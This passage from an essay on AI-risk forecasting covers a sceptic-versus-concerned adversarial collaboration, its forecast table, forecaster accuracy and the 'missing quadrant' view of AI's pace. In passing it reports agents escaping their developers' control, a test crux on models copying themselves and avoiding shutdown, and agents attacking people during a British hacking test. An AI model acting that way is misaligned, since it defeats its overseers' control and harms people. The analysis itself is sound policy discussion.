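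A good crux has to be informative and reasonably likely to go either way. Suppose someone puts the risk at 25 per cent and sees a one in five chance of a reassuring discovery. If the discovery would lower her estimate to 6.2 per cent, its absence should raise it to 29.7 per cent, because the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 25. If she expects to learn nothing that would change her estimate, the disagreement is not really about what will happen in the next few years.

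| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
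| Year AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The participants rarely persuaded one another. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public were starting to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4, which they would have learned without taking part. One of the best cruxes was whether testers would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

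Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. They largely agreed about whether very capable AI was coming, but disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The concerned group trusted long chains of reasoning more than the sceptics did. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. Agents have since escaped their developers' control, so another round with the same 22 people would show whether such evidence changes the sceptics' minds.

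The project's procedure was much better than the one in 1976. Both sides took part, moderators kept the argument civil, and the forecasts have dates. But it shared an awkward feature with Team B. Open Philanthropy, the safety network's largest funder, paid for the project, and its staff recommended many of the concerned participants. The organisers also chose people whose views were far apart, so the forecasts don't measure what AI experts in general believe. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the concerned participants.

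One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* thought the outcome counted heavily against people worried about AI risk, because a complicated argument that cannot persuade people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough. That was a fair point in 2024, but those records turned out to be a poor guide to accuracy on AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the first 38 questions from the earlier tournament. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that level in July 2025.

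This does little to support the worried group's view, because the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most accurate people were also no more or less worried about the long run than the rest. So far, short-term accuracy does not show whose estimate for 2100 to trust.

Failure to converge is also fairly normal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had tried the method, found that about 34 per cent reported a change of belief, 24 per cent reported none and 41 per cent said it was complicated. They more often gained a clearer idea of where each theory held.

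Governments may not need to wait for experts to agree on how likely an AI catastrophe is. Several sceptics thought their own forecasts worryingly high, and one wrote that "there should be no difference in the policy response" to a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of most people dying. Not everyone would agree, since the cost of precautions matters too.

They could also ask for two numbers, a lower and an upper probability. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, but it could be as high as four in six. Such a range would have helped in the 1975 quarrel between John Foster and George Carver over worst cases, by showing the president how much of the alarm came from evidence and how much from ignorance.

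### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan

A contest between two teams leaves out anyone who agrees with neither. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation for people in that position. Unlike the usual sceptics, they expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of the transformation will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations can change.

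Kapoor and colleagues complain that many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics wrongly assume a superintelligent system would overcome every obstacle, and so treat the pace of AI research as what matters. Another group defends existing professions and rules as if they should never change. In medicine, for example, AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues see that as a reason to ask whether trials could be quicker and still safe.

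To reduce risk, they would rely less on aligning models and keeping them out of the wrong hands, because they expect capable models to be widely available whatever governments do. They would put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents.

Their critics mostly attack the claim about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, arguing that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Kokotajlo's group replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI would start improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems would make such calculations irrelevant.

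This disagreement can at least be tested. Kapoor and colleagues have begun giving AI agents long, open-ended research projects, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the first agents produced. The researchers acknowledge that AI has advanced rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to verify, and they plan to repeat the tests as models improve. If reviewers start accepting the papers, the researchers' case for a slow transition will be weaker.

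*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) divides each of the safety network's main predictions into a claim about where AI is heading and a claim about how fast and how far it will go. The first claim can be right even when the second is wrong. Team B, for example, was right that the Soviet Union wanted more than parity, but expected it to build more than twice as many Backfire bombers as it did.

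Slow adoption also protects people from only some of the dangers. A hospital can take ten years to trust an AI system with its patients, and the system can do them little harm in that time. But the agents that attacked real people during a British hacking test could do so before anyone had adopted them. Resilience helps against such attacks only if the people in charge of the target have already fixed its weaknesses.
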